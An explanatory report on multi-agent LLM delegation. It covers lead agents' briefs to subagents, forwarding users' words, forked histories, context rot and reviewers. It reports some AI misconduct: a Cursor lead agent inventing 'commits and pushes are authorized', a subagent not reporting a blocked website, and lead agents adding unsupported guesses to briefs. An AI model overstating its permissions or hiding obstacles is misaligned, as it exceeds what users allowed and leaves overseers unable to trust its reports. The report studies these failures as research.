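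Single agents also made unsupported additions, but fewer than lead agents did. A single agent that searches for the wrong song can try again, because it still has the user's question and the search results in its context window. A subagent has the brief but not the user's question. The lead agent receives the subagent's answer without the search results and may have no reason to doubt the answer.

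Delegation also made it harder to recover from other problems. When a website blocked an agent from opening a page, the single agent still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for an agent forced to delegate. The single agent could see which site had blocked it and try another, whereas a lead agent learned of the block only if the subagent mentioned it. In one case, a lead agent told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which the subagent couldn't open. The subagent didn't report this, and further requests ran into the same problem. LangChain found that a lead agent can also change information when it rewords a subagent's answer for the user.

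Because of these recovery problems, unsupported additions can't account for the whole gap between 0.75 and 0.66. The averages also hide large differences between models. On growth rates from after the cutoff, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.89 as a single agent and 0.35 under forced delegation. Qwen3-30B did better under forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two changes to the instructions. Telling agents not to repeat equivalent searches had little effect. Telling subagents to report pages they couldn't open improved GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, but reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.73 to 0.64. Neither change concerned how the lead agent described the item. No experiment in the paper gave subagents the user's question, or even the item, unchanged. The study shows that lead agents introduce errors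 when they rewrite a question, but it doesn't measure how many of those errors would be avoided by forwarding the question verbatim.

### Instructions that are too specific

A brief can hinder a subagent even if every statement in it is true. Cognition saw this when it had one Devin manage others. Yan's explanation was that the managers had learned in training to delegate small pieces of work, so they gave equally prescriptive instructions for large ones. A manager that has read the one file involved can sensibly specify the exact change. On a large project, it may not have read the relevant files, and the subagent then has to choose between following the instructions and doing what the code requires. Yan wrote that Cognition had needed dedicated work to correct this and was still making improvements.

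Cognition found a similar effect when a less capable coding agent consulted a stronger model. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" got better results than narrow ones, because the stronger model could decide what was worth discussing. For example, an agent that asks how to fix line 40 is assuming that the fault is on that line.

In the forum thread *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a user of the code editor Cursor described a lead agent that was too specific. The user's team had set up a subagent with its own rules for *pull requests* (proposals to merge code changes into a project). The user called this subagent by name and wrote, "that looks great, now let's open PRs for all of these changes".

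The lead agent wrote a much longer brief. It named a data-migration project, listed changed files and guessed a branch name. It gave the subagent a procedure and a template for describing the pull requests, although the subagent already had the team's own format. It also included the sentence "User explicitly asked to open PRs - commits and pushes are authorized", which went further than anything the user had written. The user complained that the additions were unnecessary and often out of date, and that they caused the subagent to fail or to ignore its own instructions.

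Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied by quoting the instruction behind this behavior, which is to "provide a highly detailed task description with all necessary context", because the subagent can't see the user's message or the lead agent's earlier steps. The lead agent had followed that instruction, although the person replying also suggested that the particular model might be at fault. Anthropic likewise asks for extremely detailed instructions in its published prompt. Asking for this much detail is meant to prevent omissions, but it also encourages a lead agent to fill a brief with guesses and procedures when it knows less than the subagent.

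This is one user's report, which omits part of the brief and doesn't compare other ways of passing on the request. The user wanted the lead agent to forward the message as written or add only "a minimal, accurate bridge". The message probably needed the bridge, because "all of these changes" refers to a conversation that the subagent couldn't see. The subagent could have listed the changes not yet saved to the project's version-control system, but it might not have known whether the user meant all of them.

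### Whether stronger models write better briefs

In the edit-apply systems of 2024 that Yan described, a small model misread a large model's description of a code change. Builders had used descriptions because large models were bad at writing a *diff*, a list of changed lines in an exact format. The misreadings stopped once a single model did the whole job, so this history doesn't show that models became better at describing changes to one another, or that the problems with a lead agent's briefs will fade as models improve.

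In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested more directly how well models pass on a message. Each message contained twelve invented facts about a project, such as a task's owner, a quantity or a deadline. At each of six steps, a new model call rewrote the message, seeing only the previous version. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format Zeng tried. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, 61.2% to 81.7% survived, depending on the format.

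Zeng also tried instructing the models to convey every fact and to keep numbers, names and codes verbatim. With this instruction, the strong model passed on all the facts through all six steps, and the small model reached its best result, 81.7%. Without it, the strong model lost few facts, mostly when it first put the message into a new format rather than in later copying. With a strong model, the lead agent's first rewrite of the request may therefore be a greater risk than the number of agents that handle it afterwards.

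In this experiment, however, every model had to pass on everything, whereas a lead agent that divides a task has to decide which facts each subagent needs. Zeng notes that the severe losses in earlier studies came from systems whose stages transformed the content. The results show that a strong model can accurately copy a condition it has decided to include, but not how often it will make that decision correctly.

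The AppSci-Bench audit does test that decision, and stronger models did better in it too. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in their 18 attachment builds each. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7 and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. Even the weakest models passed it on in most builds. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models are worse at keeping track of details over a long task.

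They also suspect that Opus 5 left other context out of its briefs, because it scored lower in their setup than in Claude Code. With instructions to test and improve its work, it did score lower in their setup (44.7%) than in Claude Code (59.1%). Without those instructions, it scored higher in their setup (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%), so any harm from lost context wasn't consistent enough to show in both comparisons.

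Unsupported additions don't follow the same pattern. Of the four models in *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 was the most accurate as a single agent, but it lost the most accuracy when it delegated questions about facts after its training cutoff. It also added the most information to its briefs. A model that knows more can add more, but its knowledge is little help with a book published after its training. Newer models may be better at recognizing what they don't know, but these experiments didn't include any released in 2026.

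An error that gets into a message also tends to stay there. Zeng replaced one person's name with another partway through the small model's chains, and the wrong name survived the remaining three steps in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message revealed the correct name, so even a model that copied the message perfectly would have passed on the wrong one.

A ban on all additions would also block helpful ones. When Stojanovska and colleagues asked about *Sebring*, a 2016 book, the lead agent named Kristen Ashley as the author, which helped the subagent find the right work. For older books, GPT-5's additions were correct more than nine times out of ten when it was forced to delegate. The researchers therefore doubt that a simple rule against assumptions would improve results overall. But a subagent that finds an author's name in its brief can't tell whether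 the user supplied it, the lead agent knew it or the lead agent guessed.

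## Do the user's original words help a subagent or confuse it?

A subagent that has the user's request can check which details in a brief came from the user. It can also mistake the request for its own assignment. Both effects are clearest when the subagent receives the user's messages without the lead agent's replies or tool results.

### Details that survive in the user's own words

A brief could lose several kinds of detail from the two messages in the payroll example. A lead agent may leave out the prohibition "Don't contact any of them" if it expects its subagent only to read web pages.

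The user's wording also shows which conditions matter most. For example, the user says data "must" stay in the EU but would accept an annual contract if it is "clearly better". Exact names and numbers matter too, because a payroll provider may serve Spain but not Portugal, or charge by the number of employees.

Even a remark about another provider can help. The user dropped provider B because "their support was terrible", which suggests the subagent should check provider A's support too. A lead agent writing a brief about provider A could easily leave the remark out as irrelevant.

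However, the user's messages don't include anything the lead agent has learned or decided since, which was Yan's objection to copying the task.

### Four misunderstandings in the payroll task

Suppose the lead agent forwards both messages to both subagents and adds nothing. The subagent meant for provider A reads "Compare the three payroll providers" and compares all three. The other subagent does the same, so the lead agent receives two full comparisons that may disagree. Adding "research provider A" makes this less likely, but the subagent then has two instructions of different scope. It may treat the brief as a starting point and the user's request as the real goal.

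Without a brief, the subagents may also duplicate each other's work and leave gaps, because they receive identical inputs and aren't assigned different providers. If both start with provider A and stop before reaching provider C, the lead agent gets two reports on A and none on C.

The exception for annual contracts causes a different problem, because the user didn't say what a contract has to be better than. If they meant provider A's own monthly plan, the subagent can judge from provider A's price list, but if they meant everything else on offer, only the lead agent can judge, because it will receive both reports. A subagent that applies the condition on its own may find provider A's annual contract unremarkable and leave it out, and then the lead agent won't see that it is cheaper than anything provider C sells. Here, a brief that asked for all of provider A's contract terms would work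 better than the user's exact words.

Finally, the subagent can't tell which provider "the second one" is, because the list was in the lead agent's reply. If it doesn't notice that the list is missing, it might search for payroll providers and ignore the second result. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of conversations with language models, separates standalone requests from follow-ups and gives "The second one is wrong" as an example of a follow-up. It also labels whether a follow-up refers to the user's earlier message or to the model's reply.

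A short assignment such as "Research provider A only; another subagent is researching provider C" can prevent the first two misunderstandings. To prevent the other two, the lead agent has to interpret the request: it must replace "the second one" with a name and decide whether the subagent should judge annual contracts or only report them. So even a lead agent that forwards the whole request to several subagents has to write something of its own.

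### The semiconductor case

In Anthropic's semiconductor case, the instructions were too vague to divide the work effectively among the subagents. One researched the 2021 crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work.

Several subagents went wrong after the lead agent wrote them instructions with the same broad topic. Anthropic doesn't report what the user had asked, so the case doesn't show that forwarding the user's request causes such errors. If the user had asked how the current shortage was affecting laptop prices, those words would have steered the first subagent away from 2021 but wouldn't have stopped the other two from running the same searches. If the user had typed only "research the semiconductor shortage", forwarding the request would have changed nothing.

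In both versions, the subagents needed separate assignments, such as one for chip manufacturers and another for government policy. The case shows that several subagents shouldn't start from only the same broad text, whoever wrote it. No subagent in the case had both the user's words and a clear assignment, so the case doesn't show whether the user's words do harm when the assignment is clear.

Anthropic taught the lead agent to write better briefs and also gave it rules about how many subagents to use. A direct comparison might need two to four, with 10 to 15 tool calls each, while complex research might need more than ten, with clearly divided responsibilities.

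Other builders also make the lead agent responsible for dividing the work. The delegation instructions in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) require the lead agent to make subtasks concrete and self-contained, request only the output it needs next, and avoid duplicating a subagent's work. Forwarding the user's words to subagents can't prevent this duplication, because the lead agent already has those words.

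Besides duplicating work, a poor division of labor can reduce how much an agent gets done. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) required coding agents to delegate at least five subtasks while building a server to run an AI model. In one run, the main agent used about 28% of its tool calls to coordinate subagents and completed 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The researchers concluded that the outcome depended on how the agent divided the work, not on the requirement to use subagents. They didn't vary whether the subagents could read the original task.

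### Requests spread over several messages

Users often reveal what they want over several messages, so a builder who forwards the request may have to forward a series of fragments. To test how well models handle such fragments, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and solving word problems.

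One word problem asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user then reveals at most one more fact per message, and the model replies each time without knowing what the later messages will add.

Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in parts over several messages than when they received it all at once. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely on their own wrong answers. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

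Laban and Hayashi also combined the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list and told the model to take all of them into account. Models performed 95.1% as well with this prompt as with the original instructions, so the fragmented wording did little harm when the models could read all of it before answering.

The researchers then tried two ways of helping a model during a split conversation. In one, the user restated everything in a final message. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier facts in every new message. This table gives the average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks:

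| Model | Complete instruction | Pieces merged in one prompt | Pieces spread over messages | Spread, then restated at the end | Spread, with earlier facts repeated each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the restatement than with the merged prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower, although the models had the same facts in both cases. The main difference was that with the restatement, the model's earlier replies were still in its context window. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to gather their requirements into a single message and start a new conversation.

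A new subagent that receives all the user's messages at once is in a similar position to a model given the merged prompt, because it hasn't answered any of the messages before seeing the rest. The 39% drop is therefore not evidence against forwarding the user's messages, and the 95.1% figure suggests that merging them can work well.

But real messages can be harder to merge than the ones in this experiment. Laban and Hayashi made their pieces from one consistent instruction, so the pieces together gave the same information as the original. The second payroll message changes the first by removing a provider, and refers to a reply that the subagent doesn't have. A bulleted list of both messages would contain "compare the three" and "drop the second one", and the subagent would have to work out that the later instruction takes priority.

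#### Tests on newer models

Newer models still do worse when a request arrives in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four of the tasks, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 91 with complete instructions to 48.5 with split instructions. DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

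Liu and colleagues also tested a rewriting step that resembles a lead agent's brief. A separate model call turned the split conversation into one complete request, worded as if the user had written it. Given that request, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6 and DeepSeek 81.9. The rewriting instructions mattered a great deal. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7, while the more careful rewrite raised it to 73.9.

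To produce the careful rewrites, the researchers had a model derive rules from failed conversations paired with the original complete instructions. One rule was to collect every number, relationship and detail the user had provided and ignore the model's replies. So even this successful rewriting method depended on going back to the user's messages.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the simpler option of merging the messages unchanged. Laban and Hayashi's results allow a rough comparison, because GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same on complete instructions in both studies (86.8 and 86.9). It scored 84.4 with the merged pieces in the earlier study and 73.9 with the rewritten request in the later one. The studies differed in other ways, including the order of the pieces, and the simulated users reworded the pieces during the conversations. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think a model's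 rewrite is better than the user's own statements when those are complete and consistent.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) found the same weakness in five models on all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the least affected, and by 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the most affected. These losses are smaller than GPT-5.2's, but the studies averaged different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are getting better at handling split instructions.

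Li and colleagues then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This approximates forwarding only the user's side. The average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks.

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, removing the replies fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations and caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. The original failures could have come from early mistakes that remained visible in the replies. Some replies in the successful conversations probably contained useful work, such as a draft program that the final answer built on.

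The average gain was small compared with the losses from splitting the instructions. Merging the pieces recovered most of the loss in Laban and Hayashi's experiment, so a builder who forwards several messages should probably combine them into one block instead of replaying them as a conversation with the replies removed. No study has compared these two methods on the same models.

A lead agent that has answered a series of user messages is in the situation where models did worst in these experiments, so it may have misunderstood what the user wants. If it writes that misunderstanding into a brief, a subagent that sees only the brief will work from the same mistake. A subagent that also has the user's messages can at least notice the conflict. The studies scored final answers, not briefs, so they don't show how often this happens.

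### One instruction for one specialist

Scope confusion is much less likely when the lead agent has no work to divide. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has an add-on called AI Agents in which a parent agent can pass work to specialists. In *Give a parent agent possibility to forward request as is*, contributor marcus_johansson observed that users often give the parent a single instruction meant for one specialist. In that case, rewriting the instruction can only lose information, since there is no work to divide.

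The proposal was to let the parent write a short placeholder instead of a brief. The software would replace the placeholder with the instruction the parent had received and pass that to the specialist. marcus_johansson expected this to make results more consistent and to save money and time, because the parent would no longer have to write out the instruction again. Drupal lists the feature as an addition in version 1.4.0-beta1 of the add-on. Its adoption shows that the developers found the reasons persuasive, but the proposal includes no measurements to show whether forwarding improved results.

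The method suits an instruction such as "Create a content type called Event with a date field", which a specialist can carry out without the rest of the conversation. It would not have been enough for the Cursor user's request about "all of these changes", which also had only one recipient but depended on the earlier conversation.

In *Add possibility for an agent to store and read instructions*, marcus_johansson proposed using a placeholder to make the user's initial request available to each subagent when there are several. The parent agent would then write only the specifics of each assignment. The proposal was meant to address parent agents having to pass on a lot of context that was already in the user's question. Each subagent would get both the request and a brief, so it would have the user's conditions and its own part of the work. But the initial request wouldn't include later corrections,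 such as the payroll user's message dropping provider B.

### No direct comparison yet

No published experiment appears to have compared a subagent's work with and without the user's request in its brief, keeping everything else the same. So there is only indirect evidence that the user's words help a subagent or that they confuse it.

Some researchers have built systems that don't pass the user's request to subagents. In *Hermes* (2026), a reasoning system that shares its name with Nous Research's agent, the subagents receive only their assigned task, not the original problem. The delegation call that Ruan and colleagues use likewise has no field for the user's request. Leaving the request out doesn't test whether it would help, so a good result from either system would show only that subagents can work without it.

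*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of delegation with 11 models and 23,375 task runs. A lead agent could send a subtask to another model, which received only the lead agent's text and its own system prompt. The researchers varied the information the lead agent had about the other models' strengths. When the lead agent could look up profiles of the other models, it sent 29.5% of subtasks to the model with the best record on the relevant skill, up from 14.2%, but the average quality of the final results hardly changed.

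None of the conditions gave the receiving model the user's request. Even if one had, the average scores might not have shown the request's effect. In the baseline condition, lead agents delegated between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark, so most tasks had no receiving model.

*Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) describes a more closely related experiment on software engineering, which removed the instructions dividing work between a lead agent and a search subagent. The subagent's tools and the user's query in the lead agent's prompt stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of dividing the work. A test of the user's words would need to keep that division fixed and vary only whether the subagent can read the query.

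## What happens when a subagent gets the whole conversation?

A forked subagent starts with a copy of the lead agent's full history, so the lead agent doesn't have to predict which details the subagent will need. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a fork in Claude Code inherits the whole conversation and the lead agent's system prompt, tools and model. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), a paper on how agents reuse input they have already processed, describes a similar operation in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex starts the subagent from a snapshot of the lead agent's history, and the subagent then runs independently. The snapshot can't include anything the lead agent learns later.

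In the payroll task, suppose the lead agent has already opened provider A's price list and decided to report all prices in euros per employee per month. A fork has the price list and the decision, neither of which appears in the user's messages. If the lead agent starts one fork for provider A and another for provider C, both have the chosen unit in their context, so their reports should be easy to compare.

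A fork might also have prevented the hand-off losses in AppSci-Bench, because the missing field name was in the lead agent's system prompt, which a Claude Code fork inherits. A subagent can still overlook a detail in a long history.

However, much of the conversation a fork inherits may be irrelevant to its task, and irrelevant text can make the fork less accurate. The fork also inherits the lead agent's mistakes. Prompt caching makes the extra tokens cheaper, but it doesn't solve either problem.

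### Unneeded tools in LangChain's benchmark

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025), published by LangChain in June 2025, tested how agents perform when given material they don't need. The agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-4o, attempted the first 100 retail tasks from tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests. Fu-Hinthorn gave them access to a growing number of unrelated domains, up to six: home improvement, tech support, pharmacy, cars, restaurants and Spotify playlists. Each domain came with 19 tools and a set of instructions, none of which helped with the retail tasks.

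The test compared three architectures:

- a single agent with the tools and instructions for every domain
- a "swarm" of specialists, which hand control to one another and reply directly to the user
- a supervisor, which delegates to specialists and is the only agent to reply to the user

The single agent did slightly better than the swarm and the supervisor with one unrelated domain, but its score fell sharply with two or more. Its token use also rose with each added domain, while theirs stayed flat. The swarm scored slightly higher than the supervisor throughout and used fewer tokens.

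LangChain had already raised the supervisor's performance by nearly 50% with a few changes to the software. One removed handoff messages, which record the supervisor's routing decisions, from what the specialists read. Another gave the supervisor a tool for forwarding a specialist's answer to the user unchanged. Fu-Hinthorn also suggests testing different names for the delegation tool, such as "delegate to" instead of "transfer to", but doesn't report how much each change contributed.

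Fu-Hinthorn compares the supervisor's errors to a game of telephone, as Yan and Anthropic did. But most of these errors arose when the supervisor paraphrased a specialist's answer for the user. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about briefs, which go from the supervisor to the specialist. Every task also needed only one specialist, so the supervisor never had to divide a request.

Removing the handoff messages is more relevant, because it changed what the subagents read. They apparently kept the rest of the conversation, so a subagent with a long history may do better without the parts about routing. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because LangChain published them only as charts and gpt-4o came out in 2024.

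### Chroma's tests of long inputs

The single agent in LangChain's test had more tools as well as more text to read, so either could have caused its errors. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, kept the difficulty of each task the same and varied the amount of text around the relevant part. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

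In several of the experiments, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They tried eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

The researchers also added *distractors*, sentences on the same topic that didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the best writing advice the writer got from a college classmate (write every week), and a distractor gave a college professor's advice (write every day). One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. When distractors were present, GPT models often gave confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find an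 answer.

Another experiment is closer to the choice between a fork and a brief. Chroma asked models 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, giving them either a chat history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores in both conditions but didn't close the gap. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

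The short version was better than most briefs would be. It came from a dataset whose relevant passages were already labeled, and the researchers had corrected it by hand, so it contained what the model needed and almost nothing else. A lead agent writing a brief might have left out something the model needed, such as the date of the workshop.

### Newer tests of distraction

Several studies from 2026 also found that extra text can cause errors, though the harm depends on the model and the text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave models an unrelated conversation from another source along with each problem from 11 existing tests. Across seven models, this lowered the average score by 16% to 29%. Scores fell especially sharply on tasks that required tools. On tau-bench's retail tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 67.8 to 32.2,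 whereas Gemini's score on a mathematics competition fell only from 87.7 to 83.3.

The history a forked subagent inherits is more useful than an unrelated conversation, but also easier to confuse with the task. When Lee and colleagues replaced the unrelated conversation with misleading text written to resemble the problem, Gemini's retail score fell to 25.2. Instructions in the prompt didn't reliably protect models.

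Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length itself does little harm when a model only has to look something up. Small models read a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and then had to state the code. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at 0.96 or higher when the sentence was surrounded by neutral text, such as random words, even at 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 when the same amount of text consisted of other statements about secret codes.

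Liu's explanation involves *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input. Each token gets a score, and its share of the attention is

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j)),

where s is its own score and the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose the relevant token scores 10 and a thousand unrelated ones score 0. The relevant token then gets about 96% of the attention. Adding a single rival that also scores 10 cuts its share to about 49%. Across five models, the share of attention on the correct sentence predicted errors much better than the length of the text did, although Liu didn't manipulate attention to test whether it caused them.

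Most of the damage came from statements that gave the *river* a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 0.97 without such a statement and between 0.25 and 0.52 with one or more. As Liu describes the task, nothing marked one code as correct, and much of the drop in accuracy may reflect that ambiguity. Statements that gave codes for other things did little harm in these short texts. By analogy, provider C's prices in the history may not affect a subagent's research on provider A, but two different prices for provider A could cause errors unless the history makes clear which is current.

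Liu's largest model for this task had 3 billion parameters, and looking up a code is much simpler than most delegated work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on difficult searches of up to 100 turns. As a run grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they had described as uncertain, long before they filled their context windows.

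Hard questions lead to long runs, which could explain some of this. But these failures were also common in unsuccessful runs on questions that the same model usually got right. Among runs of similar length, models failed this way more often when more of their steps had been unproductive. Asking them to keep searching barely helped. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs this way without that request and 57.8% with it. A fork started after a long, fruitless search would inherit the record of that search and might give up early too.

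Xia and colleagues also let the main agent assign work to subagents that returned only summaries. Qwen3.5's average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of the seven methods they tried with it, while GLM-4.7's rose from 51.8% to 57.5%, the worst of the seven. Both models also made many more tool calls with subagents, so the main agent's shorter history may not explain all of the improvement. They tested the effect of keeping searches out of the main agent's context window, and didn't vary what the subagents read first.

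Models also differ in how well they handle their own long histories. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a model revises a website over many turns, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed relatively well with histories that could exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse as the conversation grew, but improved when the researchers limited how much it could see, even to 10,000 tokens.

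These studies don't show how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026. Xia and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their makers usually encrypt the reasoning the researchers wanted to analyze. Builders would have to measure the effect in the model their product uses.

### Mistaken conclusions in the history

A conversation history can mislead a subagent even if all of it is relevant. Suppose the payroll lead agent at first concluded that provider A doesn't serve Portugal, then found a newer page showing that it does. A fork would inherit both conclusions.

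Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this with small models in *The Delegation Danger Band*. In one task, a subagent has to find the category with the highest spending. The evidence lists two grocery purchases of $40 and $30, and three restaurant bills of $50, $25 and $40. An outdated note, written before the later restaurant bills, gives groceries as the highest category. A current note correctly gives dining. The subagent can always ignore both notes and add up the amounts itself.

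The researchers compared a fresh subagent that saw only the evidence, one that also received the current note, and one that received the evidence, the current note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one. The last arrangement represented a fork. The table gives accuracy with 32 copies, calculated from the researchers' rounded results:

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and current note | Evidence, current note and 32 outdated copies |
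|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two larger models did better with the whole package than with the evidence alone, because they used the current note and mostly ignored the outdated ones. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse. The smallest model lost as much from the outdated notes as it had gained from the current one. When equally long neutral text replaced the outdated notes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than with the evidence alone, so the length of the input didn't cause the harm.

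Few real histories contain 32 repeats of a mistake after its correction. With only one outdated copy, all four models did better than with the evidence alone. In a smaller test, the outdated notes harmed the 1.7-billion-parameter model when they came last but not when they came first. In an ordinary conversation, the correction comes after the mistake, which is the safer order.

In a more realistic version, the lead agent wrote the notes itself. It drew a conclusion from some of the transactions, revised its note after seeing the rest, and passed the result to the subagent. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with even one outdated copy than with the evidence alone, while the two larger models showed no significant harm. However, the lead agent reached a wrong conclusion and then corrected it in only some cases, 50% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 85% with the largest.

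A mistake that the lead agent never corrects is more dangerous. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the current note and kept the 32 outdated ones, accuracy fell to 0.10 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.06 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Both models could still have worked out the answer from the evidence, but they usually accepted the outdated conclusion. If larger models behave similarly, giving a fork all the tool results won't ensure that it checks the lead agent's conclusions against them.

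A brief can pass on the same mistake, and a subagent without the source page has less chance of discovering it. In all the researchers' datasets, including two based on published question-answering tests, supplying only the correct note worked better on average than supplying everything. But the researchers chose that note knowing which conclusion was correct, and a lead agent that hasn't noticed its mistake can't do that. The lead agent could instead give the subagent the sources and the user's request without its own conclusions, which is roughly what the fresh subagent received.

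### A reviewer without the history

The risk of inheriting mistakes is greatest when the subagent's job is to find them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that when Claude can start forks on its own, it may give one the work a user wants checked. The fork would have a copy of the conversation that produced the work, including all the reasons that persuaded the first agent the work was correct.

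Devin Review, Cognition's code reviewer, works best without the coding agent's context. It looks at the changed lines and reads the code to find whatever else it needs. Yan reports that it catches an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Cognition hasn't published the same figures for a reviewer that received Devin's history, so we can tell that the reviewer is useful but not how much starting without that history helps.

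Yan gives two reasons why a reviewer benefits from a clean start. Without the user's instructions, it has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something the coding agent accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure way of storing passwords. It also avoids the long history that a coding agent builds up over hours of reading files and running commands, and Yan cites Chroma's research for this second reason. Material from outside the conversation can also mislead reviewers. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated code review, identifies irrelevant code retrieved by search as a significant cause of incorrect comments.

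A controlled experiment gives Yan's claim only limited support. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of work, including programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and put five errors into each. The same model then reviewed them with different amounts of context. The F1 score combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the reviewer found:

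| What the reviewer could read | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The work only | 28.6% |
| The work and the full history | 27.1% |
| The work and the prompt that produced it | 23.8% |
| The work, the full history and a first review | 21.7% |

The reviewer that saw only the work did significantly better than one making a second review in the original conversation. Its leads over the other two reviewers weren't statistically significant, and it came first in only one of three runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Song reported significant leads over both, but later excluded a run whose records couldn't be verified.

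Song compared reviewing the work alone with reviewing it alongside its prompt. This is the nearest available test of adding the original request to a subagent's input, although Song studied reviewers rather than subagents that carry out part of a task. Adding the request didn't help and may have hurt. But most of the errors Song describes, such as wrong numbers and bugs, were recognizable without the prompt, which a reviewer would have needed to find violated instructions.

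After Devin Review reports its findings, Cognition's coding agent, Devin, uses what it knows of the user's instructions and earlier decisions to choose which findings to act on. According to Yan, this prevents the two agents from getting stuck in a loop, disobeying the user or doing work outside the task. In the payroll case, a reviewer that saw only the finished comparison might notice that provider A's annual total doesn't match its monthly price. It might also recommend asking the providers for quotes, which the lead agent would have to reject because the user said not to contact them.

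### An adviser with the full history

Cognition reached the opposite conclusion for its "smart friend", a stronger model that a cheaper, faster working model can consult when it gets stuck. Yan found that sharing only part of the working model's context could leave out something the stronger model needed. Giving the stronger model a copy of the full context was "a reasonable 80/20 solution", one that gets most of the benefit for little effort.

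A working model that asks a stronger model for help may not understand the problem, so it can't reliably write a brief with the details that would reveal its mistake. With the full history, the stronger model can see what the working model has tried and raise problems it wasn't asked about. Even a fork includes only what the working model has already seen. If the working model never opened an important file, Yan wants the stronger model to tell it to read the file and ask again, because otherwise the stronger model often makes up theories about the contents.

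In Cognition's first version, its own SWE-1.5 model asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for advice. It didn't work well enough. SWE-1.5 was poor at recognizing when it needed help and at choosing what to ask. The setup worked better when both models were strong, and Cognition has used Claude and GPT models together this way. Yan reports gains on the hardest problems but gives no measurements and doesn't compare a fork with a carefully written brief.

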